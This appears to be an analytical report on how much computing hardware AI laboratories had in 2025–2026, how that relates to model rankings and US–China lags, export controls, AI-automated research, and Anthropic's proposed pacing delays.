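| 1–7 November | Claude Opus 5.5 (59) | GPT-6 Astra (57) | Google, with Gemini 4 Carbon (60) |
| 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (at least 62) | GPT-6.2 Astra (62) | Anthropic |

First place passed from Anthropic to Google and back in three weeks. Souissi's *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (2026) ranked Google first in the week of 1–7 November. By 17 November, Google was third, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). No company's stock of chips can have changed much in that time, so the changes in first place mostly reflect when each company released its next model.

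OpenAI was right that a shortage of compute would hurt Anthropic's business. Kim complained in April that Claude often went down under heavy demand, and Anthropic later paid high prices for extra capacity. But seven months of releases don't support the stronger claim that OpenAI's lead in compute would give it better models, though they don't refute it either, partly because OpenAI was mostly describing 2027 and later. Anthropic also responded by buying much more compute, which suggests its managers agreed with OpenAI about how much compute matters.

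### Meta

Meta is the best example of a project with a lot of hardware and disappointing models. In 2024 it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, using about twice as many operations as GPT-4's training took. Late that year it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, about 15% of its AI compute, for its next models. It trained the largest of these models, Llama 4 Behemoth, on 32,000 H100s and never released it.

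In 2025 Meta began hiring many researchers from its rivals, and spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised its new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute" and more compute per researcher than anyone else.

The laboratory's first major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Tech Jack Solutions' *Meta's Muse Spark Scores 154 on Epoch AI's Index* reports that it scored 154 on the ECI, when the best model had 158. That score roughly matched Gemini 3 Pro's, five months after Google released that model. By July a new version had raised Muse Spark's score on the Artificial Analysis index from 43 to 51, but Anthropic's best model had 60. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) found that the new version was still behind the leaders in multi-step office work.

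Meta's improvement could be due to its new staff, but its laboratory also had about four times as much compute at the end of 2025 as a year earlier. Since both changed at once, it is hard to say which mattered more. The earlier failure is easier to interpret. Meta had one of the world's largest training clusters but didn't release its largest model, and more chips alone would probably not have fixed that.

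Meta's later releases also show that it does not always aim for the best model. Muse Ember, released in November, scored only 36, but it matched Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at a third of the cost per task. In October, another Meta model, Muse Wonder Full, had the best result on one of the index's nine tests.

### SpaceXAI

SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five at the end of 2025, despite its reputation for having more hardware than its models justify. It had built its first cluster of 100,000 chips by September 2024. At the end of that year it had about as much compute as Anthropic, but a year later it had only half as much as Anthropic did.

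Its models did better than this suggests. Grok was second on Arena in March 2026. Tests of practical work were less favourable. Grok 4.3 scored only 38 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use in August. Grok 4.5, released in July, scored 56, and Grok 4.6 reached 61 a month later, level with OpenAI's best, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026).

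SpaceX had rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic before these two releases, but it had also been expanding Colossus 2, so its laboratory probably had almost twice as much compute in mid-2026 as at the end of 2025. The releases are therefore little evidence that hardware doesn't matter much. SpaceX had also bought Cursor, which makes coding software, and the two teams were developing models together. Cursor's staff and data may have helped too, since Grok 4.6 was strongest at multi-step tasks such as coding.

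By late October no Grok model scored above 50, while OpenAI's best scored 57. Some of that drop may be because Artificial Analysis replaced several of its tests that month. SpaceX began renting another 280,000 H100-equivalents to Google in October, too late to explain results published the same month.

### Why do the rankings differ from the hardware?

#### Compute spent on users

OpenAI has around a billion users, and in 2025 it used a larger share of its compute to serve them than Anthropic used to serve its customers. At the end of the year, OpenAI had around 0.87 million H100-equivalents left for research and training. Anthropic had about 0.71 million, assuming it divided its chips the same way as its spending. That is 82% of OpenAI's research compute, although Anthropic had 68% of OpenAI's total compute. If progress rises with the square root of research compute, Anthropic would have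 progressed only about 10% more slowly than OpenAI.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have been even closer in research compute in early 2026, when Anthropic used less than a third of its compute to serve customers. If OpenAI still used half of its compute that way, Anthropic needed only three-quarters of OpenAI's total to have equal research compute. OpenAI put Anthropic's total at 1.4 gigawatts and its own at 1.9, which is almost exactly that ratio.

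This explanation doesn't fit Google well. Its parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 under a budget line that is mostly AI research, and Google pays much less for its own chips than OpenAI pays to rent Nvidia's. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind may have had about a million H100-equivalents for research and training alone. That is probably more than OpenAI or Anthropic had, yet DeepMind's best model was behind theirs for much of 2026.

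#### Talent, data and methods

Google is therefore the clearest sign that something besides hardware matters, though it is hard to tell what. In May, Epoch AI thought Google DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding tasks that a model does largely by itself. These tasks were becoming the main reason businesses bought AI, and they make up a large part of the Artificial Analysis index. DeepMind may have had less suitable training data, worked on other things, or put its best people elsewhere.

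Google's recovery suggests that its problem was not very deep. No Google model had reached 51 on the index by mid-July (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first less than four months later. A laboratory with plenty of compute may be able to correct a bad choice of method quickly because it can train another large model. Meta took longer to recover and had to replace much of its staff first.

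Rankings also depend on how much compute a model uses to answer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting, which cost $0.98 per task, and 58 at its highest, which cost $10.04. That 23-point difference is nearly three times the gap between Anthropic and Google on the same day. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within four points of Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost. A laboratory could come first on the index even if it could not afford to serve its best setting to millions of people, because a test has a limited number of tasks.

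#### Delay

Chips bought this year may not improve a model until next year. SpaceXAI's first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 were running by October 2025, and Grok 4.5 appeared nine months later. Data center construction can also run late. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, reported in September that very large projects were behind schedule and that both companies were looking for sites of 20–30 megawatts in the meantime. Forty 25-megawatt sites would provide one gigawatt.

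Older compute figures predict the Arena ranks of March 2026 worse than later figures do, whereas they should predict them better if delay were the main reason for the mismatch. At the end of 2024, Epoch AI's medians were 420,000 H100-equivalents for DeepMind, 384,000 for OpenAI, 248,000 for Meta, 209,000 for Anthropic and 203,000 for SpaceXAI. The rank correlation between these and the Arena results is −0.5. The estimates are too uncertain to give this number much weight, but it doesn't support the idea that the right delay would make the two orders match.

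### All five have a great deal of compute

The best reply from someone who thinks hardware decides is that these five laboratories are a poor test, because they were all selected for having the most compute in the United States and differ too little in how much they have. At the end of 2025, the largest had less than three times as much as the smallest, and OpenAI had only about 1.5 times as much as Anthropic.

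Mertens and colleagues' equation suggests that such differences should matter little. If each laboratory's largest training run is proportional to its total compute, a model that scores 50% with Anthropic's hardware would score 52–53% with OpenAI's, and one that scores 50% with SpaceXAI's would score 55–59% with OpenAI's. Anthropic could cancel OpenAI's advantage by using its compute 1.5 times as efficiently, which is a small gain even compared with the differences in efficiency between a single company's models.

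SpaceXAI had about 12,000 times as much compute as a university group renting 50 H100s. By the same equation, a model that scores 50% with SpaceXAI's hardware would score only 4–13% with the university's. Applying the equation to such a large difference is risky, but it's hard to doubt that the university's model would be much worse, since no university group has a model near the top of these rankings.

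The reply explains why universities are absent from the top, but not why Kimi K3 came third overall in July, ahead of SpaceXAI, Meta and Google. Its developer, Moonshot AI, is Chinese, and Chinese companies together owned only about 5% of the world's AI compute.

Amazon and Microsoft each own far more compute than SpaceXAI, but neither was among the six developers with a model at 51 or above in July. They rent much of their hardware to others, and Epoch AI does not know how much their own AI teams can use. Owning many chips therefore seems to help only if the owner gives enough of them to teams trying to build a leading model. Among projects that do this, a hundredfold difference in compute probably matters a great deal, but better methods or a later release date can easily outweigh a 1.5-fold difference.

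### Models that are not on sale

All these rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, which may not include a laboratory's best. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos only to a small group of partner companies. The technology analyst Ben Thompson suggested that Anthropic might not have had enough compute to offer the model to everyone, and OpenAI quoted this in its memo. If Thompson was right, the public rankings that spring depended on which companies had enough compute to serve a strong model, as well as on which could build one.

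A company may also delay a release for safety reasons, or to keep competitors from learning from the model's answers. The rankings don't show how often this happens or which laboratory gains most from it. An unreleased model also isn't necessarily a strong one, as Llama 4 Behemoth probably shows.

Unreleased models matter most if laboratories use them for research. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. A laboratory with spare chips could let its researchers run many copies of an unreleased model and get well ahead in building the next one, even while its best public model was in second place.

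## How long does a hardware lead last?

A project with a tenth of its rival's compute is less than a year behind if its own resources keep growing as fast as the leading laboratories' have. The calculation behind this is short. Let R be the leader's effective compute divided by the follower's, and let G be the factor by which the follower's effective compute grows each year. After t years, the follower has G^t times what it has today, so it reaches the leader's present level when G^t = R. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

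lag = ln R / ln G

with the lag in years.

G multiplies the follower's yearly growth in hardware by its yearly gain in the efficiency of its methods. Suppose its hardware grows fourfold per year, about as fast as Anthropic's spending on compute, and its methods become 3.5 times as efficient. G is then 4 × 3.5 = 14. The 3.5 is consistent with the results of Mertens and colleagues, who found that shared progress was worth 7.5 times the compute between two periods whose midpoints are about 19 months apart, or roughly 3.5-fold per year. On a mathematics test they found an 11-fold gain, or about 4.4-fold per year.

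The table gives the lag in months for three rates of hardware growth, with methods improving 3.5-fold per year in each case.

| Leader's advantage (R) | Follower's hardware grows fourfold (G = 14) | Follower's hardware doubles (G = 7) | Follower's hardware is frozen (G = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.36 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 3.5 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 12.0 |
| 7 | 8.8 | 12.0 | 18.6 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 14.2 | 22.1 |
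| 100 | 20.9 | 28.4 | 44.1 |

The first row shows OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in 2025, which is about six weeks when G is 14. At that rate, doubling the leader's advantage adds only three months to the lead, so a fairly large error in R changes the estimate little. The follower's growth matters more. A tenfold advantage lasts about 10 months against a follower that keeps buying chips, and 22 months against one that can't buy any.

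Moravec estimated that a hundredfold advantage was worth about seven years. This follows from the same formula with G = 2, because he assumed that computing power doubled every year and left out better methods and growing budgets. With G = 14, the same advantage lasts 21 months. A slump in AI investment would make existing leads last longer. If budgets stopped growing, cheaper chips would still contribute a factor of about 1.4 per year and better methods a factor of 3.5, so G would be about 5 and a hundredfold lead would last almost three years.

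The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Capability depends only on effective compute. Meta's trouble with Llama 4 shows that a project can be further behind than its hardware implies.
- Both projects start with equally good methods. If the follower's methods are half as efficient, R is twice the hardware ratio.
- The follower grows steadily. Real projects receive chips in batches and release models months apart, so a lag of six weeks can easily disappear between two releases.
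- The follower does all its own work. If it can copy the leader's model or methods, it may catch up much sooner.

The lag is also not the time until the lead ends. If both projects grow equally fast, it never changes.

### Testing the formula on China

Chinese laboratories are the best available test, because the United States has restricted their access to leading chips since October 2022 and many analysts try to measure how far behind they are. Dan Wang wrote in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026) that the United States had roughly seven times as much compute as China and that American laboratories led by six to nine months. With R = 7 and G = 14, the formula gives just under nine months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one, for which the formula gives ten months.

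This close agreement is partly luck, because Chinese hardware has probably not grown fourfold per year. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that export controls and limited capital restrict Chinese laboratories' access to compute, especially at startups. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. If Chinese hardware only doubles each year, a sevenfold gap amounts to a 12-month lead, which is longer than most measured lags.

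However, the national ratio overstates the gap between individual projects. Parrack estimates that a leading US laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, presumably because more laboratories and other users share the American total. With a 3.5-fold gap and Chinese hardware doubling each year, the formula gives a lag of 7.7 months, which is back in the measured range. The formula therefore works about as well with one plausible pair of numbers as with another, and the most one can say is that China's lag is roughly what one would expect from its hardware.

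Parrack describes the American lead as years in compute but only a few months in research. Both can be true. If Chinese hardware grew 2.5-fold per year, about as fast as the computing power of the chips sold worldwide, China would need 2.4 years to own as many chips as the United States has now. It would need much less time to match today's American models, because methods would improve too.

Other measurements of the lag vary a good deal. Chan put it at several months or more. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Mozilla report put Chinese models with published weights four months behind the American frontier, though they trailed by more on some tests. Parekh wrote in late November that the American lead was lengthening to nine months, from three to six.

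Some analysts measure the gap in test scores instead. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, after an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper and may have used a different measure.

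A percentage gap in test scores is a poor measure of how far behind a project is in time. If the best score on a test rises by 20% per year, a follower 6% behind is about four months late, but if it rises by 10% per year, the same follower is about eight months late. As tests become easier for the best models, the gap in scores can also shrink while the gap in time stays the same.

Still, more chips probably don't explain why the gap in scores narrowed. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* forecasts that the compute gap won't peak until 2027, even if Washington takes a relaxed approach to controls. Bloomberg Intelligence thought Chinese companies were using compute more efficiently and might be giving up some performance to do so. It cited Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, which topped a worldwide ranking for multi-step coding, and the later success of Moonshot's Kimi.

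China may also care less about reaching general AI first. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything depended on compute and on getting there first, but that Chinese policymakers are more interested in efficient models and wide adoption. If so, part of the measured lag reflects a choice about what to build.

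#### What if China pooled its chips?

If a single Chinese project had held all the chips that Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025, roughly a million H100-equivalents, it would have had a little over half of OpenAI's compute. The formula would put it only about two and a half months behind. Parrack lists such pooling as the first objection to relying on the American advantage in compute.

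A pooled project would have to use chips in many places at once. Developers do this by training a copy of the model at each site on part of the data and periodically combining the results, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) explains. Newer methods reduce communication between sites by a factor of up to 500. One group trained a model called INTELLECT-1 over ordinary internet connections, and its sites exchanged results only every 38 minutes.

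Models trained this way had only about 10 billion weights and did worse on tests than others of their size, though their developers were mainly trying to show that the method could work. OpenAI and Google have used several data centres at once to train much larger models. Kryś and colleagues stress that these methods let a project spread its chips across more places but don't reduce the number it needs. A pooled Chinese project is therefore technically plausible, but it would have to take chips from companies that use them to serve customers.

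### How followers catch up without matching the hardware

#### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a follower catching up quickly. It reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed to comply with the export limits of the time. Meta had used about eight times as many chips to train Llama 3 405B. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and reported that it was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and coding. OpenAI had shown the first version of o1 four months earlier.

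By the formula, a four-month lag corresponds to a roughly 2.4-fold gap in effective compute. The gap in hardware was probably much larger, since OpenAI had about 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. One explanation for the short lag is that DeepSeek had good methods. Another is that reasoning models were new, and laboratories had not yet used much compute for the reinforcement learning that produced them. A follower needs little compute to copy a new idea while even the leader is still using it on a small scale.

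DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. That figure leaves out experiments, salaries and earlier models, though many people took it as the cost of developing V3. DeepSeek's R1 is good evidence that a competent laboratory can follow a leader on much less hardware, but weaker evidence that such a laboratory could have got there first, because OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked.

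#### Published weights

DeepSeek and many other Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which greatly shortens the lag for anyone with too little compute to train a leading model. SpaceXAI had about 12,000 times the compute of a university group with 50 H100s. If the group's budget stays the same, so that it gains only from cheaper chips and better methods, the formula gives a lag of almost six years. But the group can download a Chinese model that is perhaps four months behind the frontier, if it can afford enough chips to run it.

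The university now has a good model but can't build a better one. Someone with much more hardware had to train the model first, so published weights bring followers closer together but don't put any of them in the lead. A follower could overtake the original developers only by improving the model faster than they do, which would again require compute or better ideas.

#### Training on a rival's answers

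A follower can benefit from the compute a leader spent on finding good answers by training on the answers of the leader's model, which is called distillation. If distillation makes the follower's training three times as efficient, a tenfold gap in hardware becomes a 3.3-fold gap in effective compute, and the lag falls from 10.5 months to 5.5.

Training on the leader's answers helps other laboratories catch up only while the leader sells access to its best model. If the leader keeps that model for its own research, outsiders have none of its answers to train on, so lags measured on public models may understate the lead.

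#### Smuggled and rented chips

Parekh credits three things from the United States with keeping Chinese companies close to the frontier: smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in nearby countries, and American models' answers. Nobody knows exactly how many chips smugglers brought in, but *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. If those chips were as efficient as the ones OpenAI was renting at the end of 2025, they would amount to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than all the computing power Chinese companies officially owned at that time.

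Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports a much smaller figure, based on trade data suggesting that smugglers sent $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At $38 billion per gigawatt of data centre, that would be about 0.1 gigawatts. Either most smuggled chips took other routes or one of the estimates is badly wrong. If the larger estimate is right, comparisons that leave out smuggled chips greatly overstate the American advantage, and DeepSeek and its competitors have been less efficient than they seem.

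### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import a leading chip could often rent one in another country. On 15 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, announced a rule meant to keep companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November.

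According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or risk losing future exports. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

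"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 in about two months on a cluster nearly three times that size, so the same run would take about five months on 760 chips. Under the rule, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to repeat an important model of 2024, but nowhere near enough to train a leading model of 2026.

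A company could try to rent just under the limit in several places, so the rule adds together "linked" data centres, meaning those that share work over a network. But the less often sites have to communicate, the harder the links are to detect. Kryś and colleagues had warned in 2025 that developers could avoid regulation by dividing a training run among several cloud providers. Detecting this would probably require the providers to share information about their customers.

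Rhodium Group modelled two scenarios for what might happen next. In the first, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud providers. In the second, the United States strictly enforces its controls on rental and smuggling and withdraws licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The ratios below compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. The lags in brackets come from the formula with G = 14.

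| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with China | 7 (9 months) | 5 (7 months) | 3 (5 months) |
| Strict controls | 12 (11 months) | 17 (13 months) | 5 (7 months) |

Strict controls double the gap in hardware in a single year, but by this calculation they add only two or three months to China's lag in 2027 and two to six months in 2030.

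The formula probably underestimates the effect, because controls also slow the follower's growth. With a twelvefold gap, the lag would be 15 months if Chinese hardware only doubled each year, and almost two years if it didn't grow at all. Researchers with fewer chips can also run fewer experiments, so their methods might improve less than 3.5-fold per year. But Chinese companies will keep making progress. Parekh reports that Huawei, which makes its own AI chips, is becoming central to China's AI industry, and in Rhodium Group's second scenario the gap in 2030 depends more on the success of Chinese chipmakers than on anything else.

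The rule can't have caused the growing American lead that Parekh estimated, because it was only ten days old when he published his estimate. A lag measured today depends on the chips that Chinese laboratories could use over the past several months. Existing data centres can continue until February, so any effect on new models probably won't be visible until the second half of 2027.

### Would AI that does AI research lengthen the lead?

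So far, both projects have improved at a steady rate. That could change if a laboratory's models start doing much of its research, because the laboratory with the best models would then also have the best researchers. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over what happens if models can build their successors without human help. One side, which includes Anthropic, thinks the leader might gain a decisive advantage within months. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is on the other side and sees such self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI.

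Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and argues that the main task for democracies is to avoid wasting their advantage. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China.

#### Experiments or researchers?

The dispute depends partly on whether ideas or experiments limit AI research now. Researchers come up with ideas and interpret results, while chips run the experiments. Millions of AIs working as researchers could speed up research enormously if ideas are scarce, but they would mostly wait for chips if experiments are scarce.

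Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%, and it measures how easily one can replace the other. A simple model gives research output as

Y = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is research labour, C is compute for experiments, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). When the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = √(L × C). The next table shows how much research speeds up if labour grows while compute for experiments stays the same.

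| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times as fast | 2.0 times as fast |
| 1 | 3.2 times as fast | 32 times as fast |
| 2 | 4.3 times as fast | 266 times as fast |

If the elasticity of substitution between AI researchers and chips is 0.5, adding researchers could at most double the pace of research, but if it is 2, enough of them could do centuries of research in a year. It is hard to tell from past data which value is right, because laboratories have usually hired researchers and bought chips at the same time.

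Better judgement about which experiments to run can partly make up for a shortage of chips. A researcher who picks experiments that are twice as informative learns as much with 1,000 chips as another learns with 2,000. Forecasters call this skill research taste. If AI systems acquire a lot of it, they can speed up research even when chips are scarce.

#### The evidence from Anthropic

The strongest recent evidence comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and employees. METR combined many tests into one score and found that it had risen by 29 points per year since October 2025, compared with 15 before, which is about 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from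 1.1 to 2.9 times.

METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the acceleration, but it removed the supporting evidence from the public report, so outsiders can't check the conclusion that matters most here. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old pace, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

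Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this figure of 1.7 in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They point out that a 1.7-fold acceleration requires much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. In the simple model above, with compute for experiments unchanged, it would require 2.6 times as much research labour if the elasticity is 2, and 5.7 times as much if it is 0.5.

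The acceleration is consistent with all three rows of the table, so it doesn't show which elasticity is right. It does suggest that, as of late 2026, a shortage of experiments hadn't stopped AI from speeding up research. If the elasticity is 0.5, though, Anthropic has already had most of the benefit of automation, and automating further would add little unless the company also bought more chips or its models got better at choosing experiments.

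Lifland and colleagues expect much more. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Their methods give different dates. Extending the recent growth in research taste gives July or September 2027, while extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their main model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model put the chance of such an acceleration by November below 4%. That large error is a reason to treat the model's new dates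 with caution, although the model erred by underestimating the acceleration.

#### What automation does to the gap

Before automation, a laboratory with few chips could partly compensate with good researchers. Once AI does the research, chips supply both the researchers and the experiments, so a laboratory with 3.5 times as many chips can run 3.5 times as many of both. In the simple model, this gives it 3.5 times the research input, whatever the elasticity is. The elasticity therefore affects how much everyone speeds up more than it affects how much faster the leader is.

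Extra compute speeds up research less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute might make research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, or roughly the square root of 3.5.

Suppose that the follower's methods improve 3.5-fold per year, the leader's research is 1.9 times as fast, and neither learns anything from the other. The leader's methods improve about 10.8-fold per year (3.5^1.9). If both also expand their hardware fourfold per year, the leader's advantage in effective compute grows from 3.5-fold to about 10.8-fold in the first year, and the follower's lag from just under 6 months to almost 11. After two years, the lag is about 16 months. In this case, automated research would lengthen the lead considerably even if the hardware gap stayed the same.

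But the calculation depends on the leader keeping its methods secret. Parrack warns that China could take much or all of the American lead overnight by copying models, stealing weights or learning how laboratories train their models. Parrack also warns that the laboratories are not on track to defend themselves against a state. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the instructions for training it and perhaps the weights too.

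A Chinese laboratory that stole the leader's model would begin level with the leader. But it would still have fewer chips, so it could run fewer AI researchers and experiments and would start to fall behind again unless it kept stealing. At the national level, Parrack expects the United States to be able to run about nine times as many AI workers as China, even if their models are equally good. That advantage matters more for who deploys AI first than for who builds it first.

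### Does delaying a training run delay capability?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that AI companies need to slow down, though he considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. Among other steps, Anthropic is delaying the main training run of its next model by six weeks while its other research continues. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a figure Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

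So delaying one important use of the hardware by six weeks sets capability back by only about 6% of that time. The small effect makes sense because final training runs use only a small part of a laboratory's research compute. During the delay, researchers can use the chips for experiments or for reinforcement learning on existing models, and the next model will benefit from most of what they learn.

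A second measure is shorter but has a larger effect. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay, which says that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggests that a law could require 60 to 90 days. If companies applied these waits to every new model, Lifland's model gives the following median delays.

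| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström, who considers Amodei's offer hopelessly inadequate, supposes that superintelligence is six generations of models away. Six 14-day waits would delay it by 84 days if all research stopped during each one. The modelled delay is less than half as long because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

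A waiting period has more effect than a late training run because it keeps each new, better AI researcher out of the research loop, while a late training run causes only one delay and leaves the loop running. But these results all come from versions of one model, and its makers had just found that it underestimated recent progress. A different model might give quite different delays.

A 60- to 90-day delay could use up between about a fifth and a half of a six- to nine-month American lead, at least in automating white-collar work, if Chinese laboratories kept their current pace. They might slow down, because some of them train on the answers of American models and would also have to wait longer for those.

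Parrack thinks the United States can slow down without falling behind China because it has so much more compute. An American laboratory with 3.5 times as many chips as a Chinese one could match the Chinese laboratory's research speed using about 29% of its own chips, as long as their models and methods were equally good. It could use the other 71% to serve customers or to work on safety and security.

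## Could a narrow project still get there first?

The five best-equipped frontier laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its median estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the chips in use if new ones take three months to install, and about 51% if they take six.

Not all of the rest went to narrow projects. Epoch AI has no full breakdown, but its list of likely users includes smaller language model developers and companies that run models with published weights, as well as biology, robotics, image generation and recommendation systems. Recommendation is probably the largest narrow use, and it took about half of Meta's AI chips in mid-2025.

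### Why advertising systems have not become general

Meta's main advertising model, GEM, predicts whether a person will click on an ad or buy something after seeing it. Meta (2025) credits the model with 5% more purchases and other "conversions" from Instagram ads and 3% more from Facebook ads. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports that by August 2026 GEM was training on several thousand of the newest GPUs and its training compute had grown fourfold in a year.

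Small improvements are worth a lot at Meta's scale. Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) reports advertising revenue of $59.4 billion for the quarter. If 3% more conversions brought in 3% more revenue, Meta would gain about $7 billion per year. Meta measured the improvements itself, and advertisers may not pay proportionally more for the extra conversions. But Epoch AI also thinks better recommendations could have added tens of billions of dollars per year to Meta's revenue.

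Despite all this money and hardware, GEM can't write a program or prove a theorem. The main reason is probably that it learns to predict clicks. A language model predicts the next word of a mathematics textbook better if it can do some mathematics, but a model can predict clicks well from simpler patterns. Mark Zuckerberg told investors on a call in early 2026 that Meta's recommendation systems had so far used only "statistical patterns of what types of people engage with what content" (Meta, 2026).

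GEM's structure suits that task. It has trillions of "sparse" parameters, which are mostly entries in huge tables describing particular users and items, and only billions of "dense" ones, which process every example. An entry for one advertisement is of little use for anything else. GEM also has to respond very quickly. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) says that advertising systems must retrieve and rank thousands of advertisements within milliseconds, so they don't have time to work through a problem in steps as a reasoning model does.

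General models are now beginning to do this work. By July 2026 a language model was analysing every public post in Instagram's main feed and every public short video. Meta had also begun using language models to predict the best advertisement for a person instead of scoring each candidate separately. An early pilot raised one kind of conversion by only 1%, but it suggests that the narrow system may eventually become one application of a general model.

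Moravec complained that narrow projects took resources that general research needed, but Meta's advertising business now pays for its general AI laboratory. Meta spent $31.1 billion on capital projects in the second quarter of 2026 and had only $784 million of free cash flow left. According to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*, Zuckerberg has said that if major advances in general AI take longer than expected, the company will use the extra compute to improve recommendations and advertisements. This fallback makes it less risky for Meta to buy chips early, an advantage that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly lack.

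### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. DeepMind began developing AlphaFold in 2018 to predict this shape from the sequence of amino acids. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 dominated CASP, a contest to predict protein shapes that the organisers know but have not yet released.

AlphaFold 2 needed surprisingly little compute. The largest figure Thompson and colleagues give for a CASP program is about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, and that program is evidently AlphaFold 2. GPT-3, from the same year, took 25 times as much. A university group with 50 H100s could now repeat the calculation in about a week, for roughly $20,000. DeepMind's real costs were much higher, because it also had to pay its researchers and run the experiments that preceded the final version.

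Thompson and colleagues find that ten times as much compute was associated with a score 6.7 points higher on CASP's 100-point accuracy scale. But they had usable data for only five programs, and the program with the most compute also had the best new method. The result is therefore weak evidence that another laboratory could have matched AlphaFold 2 by buying more chips.

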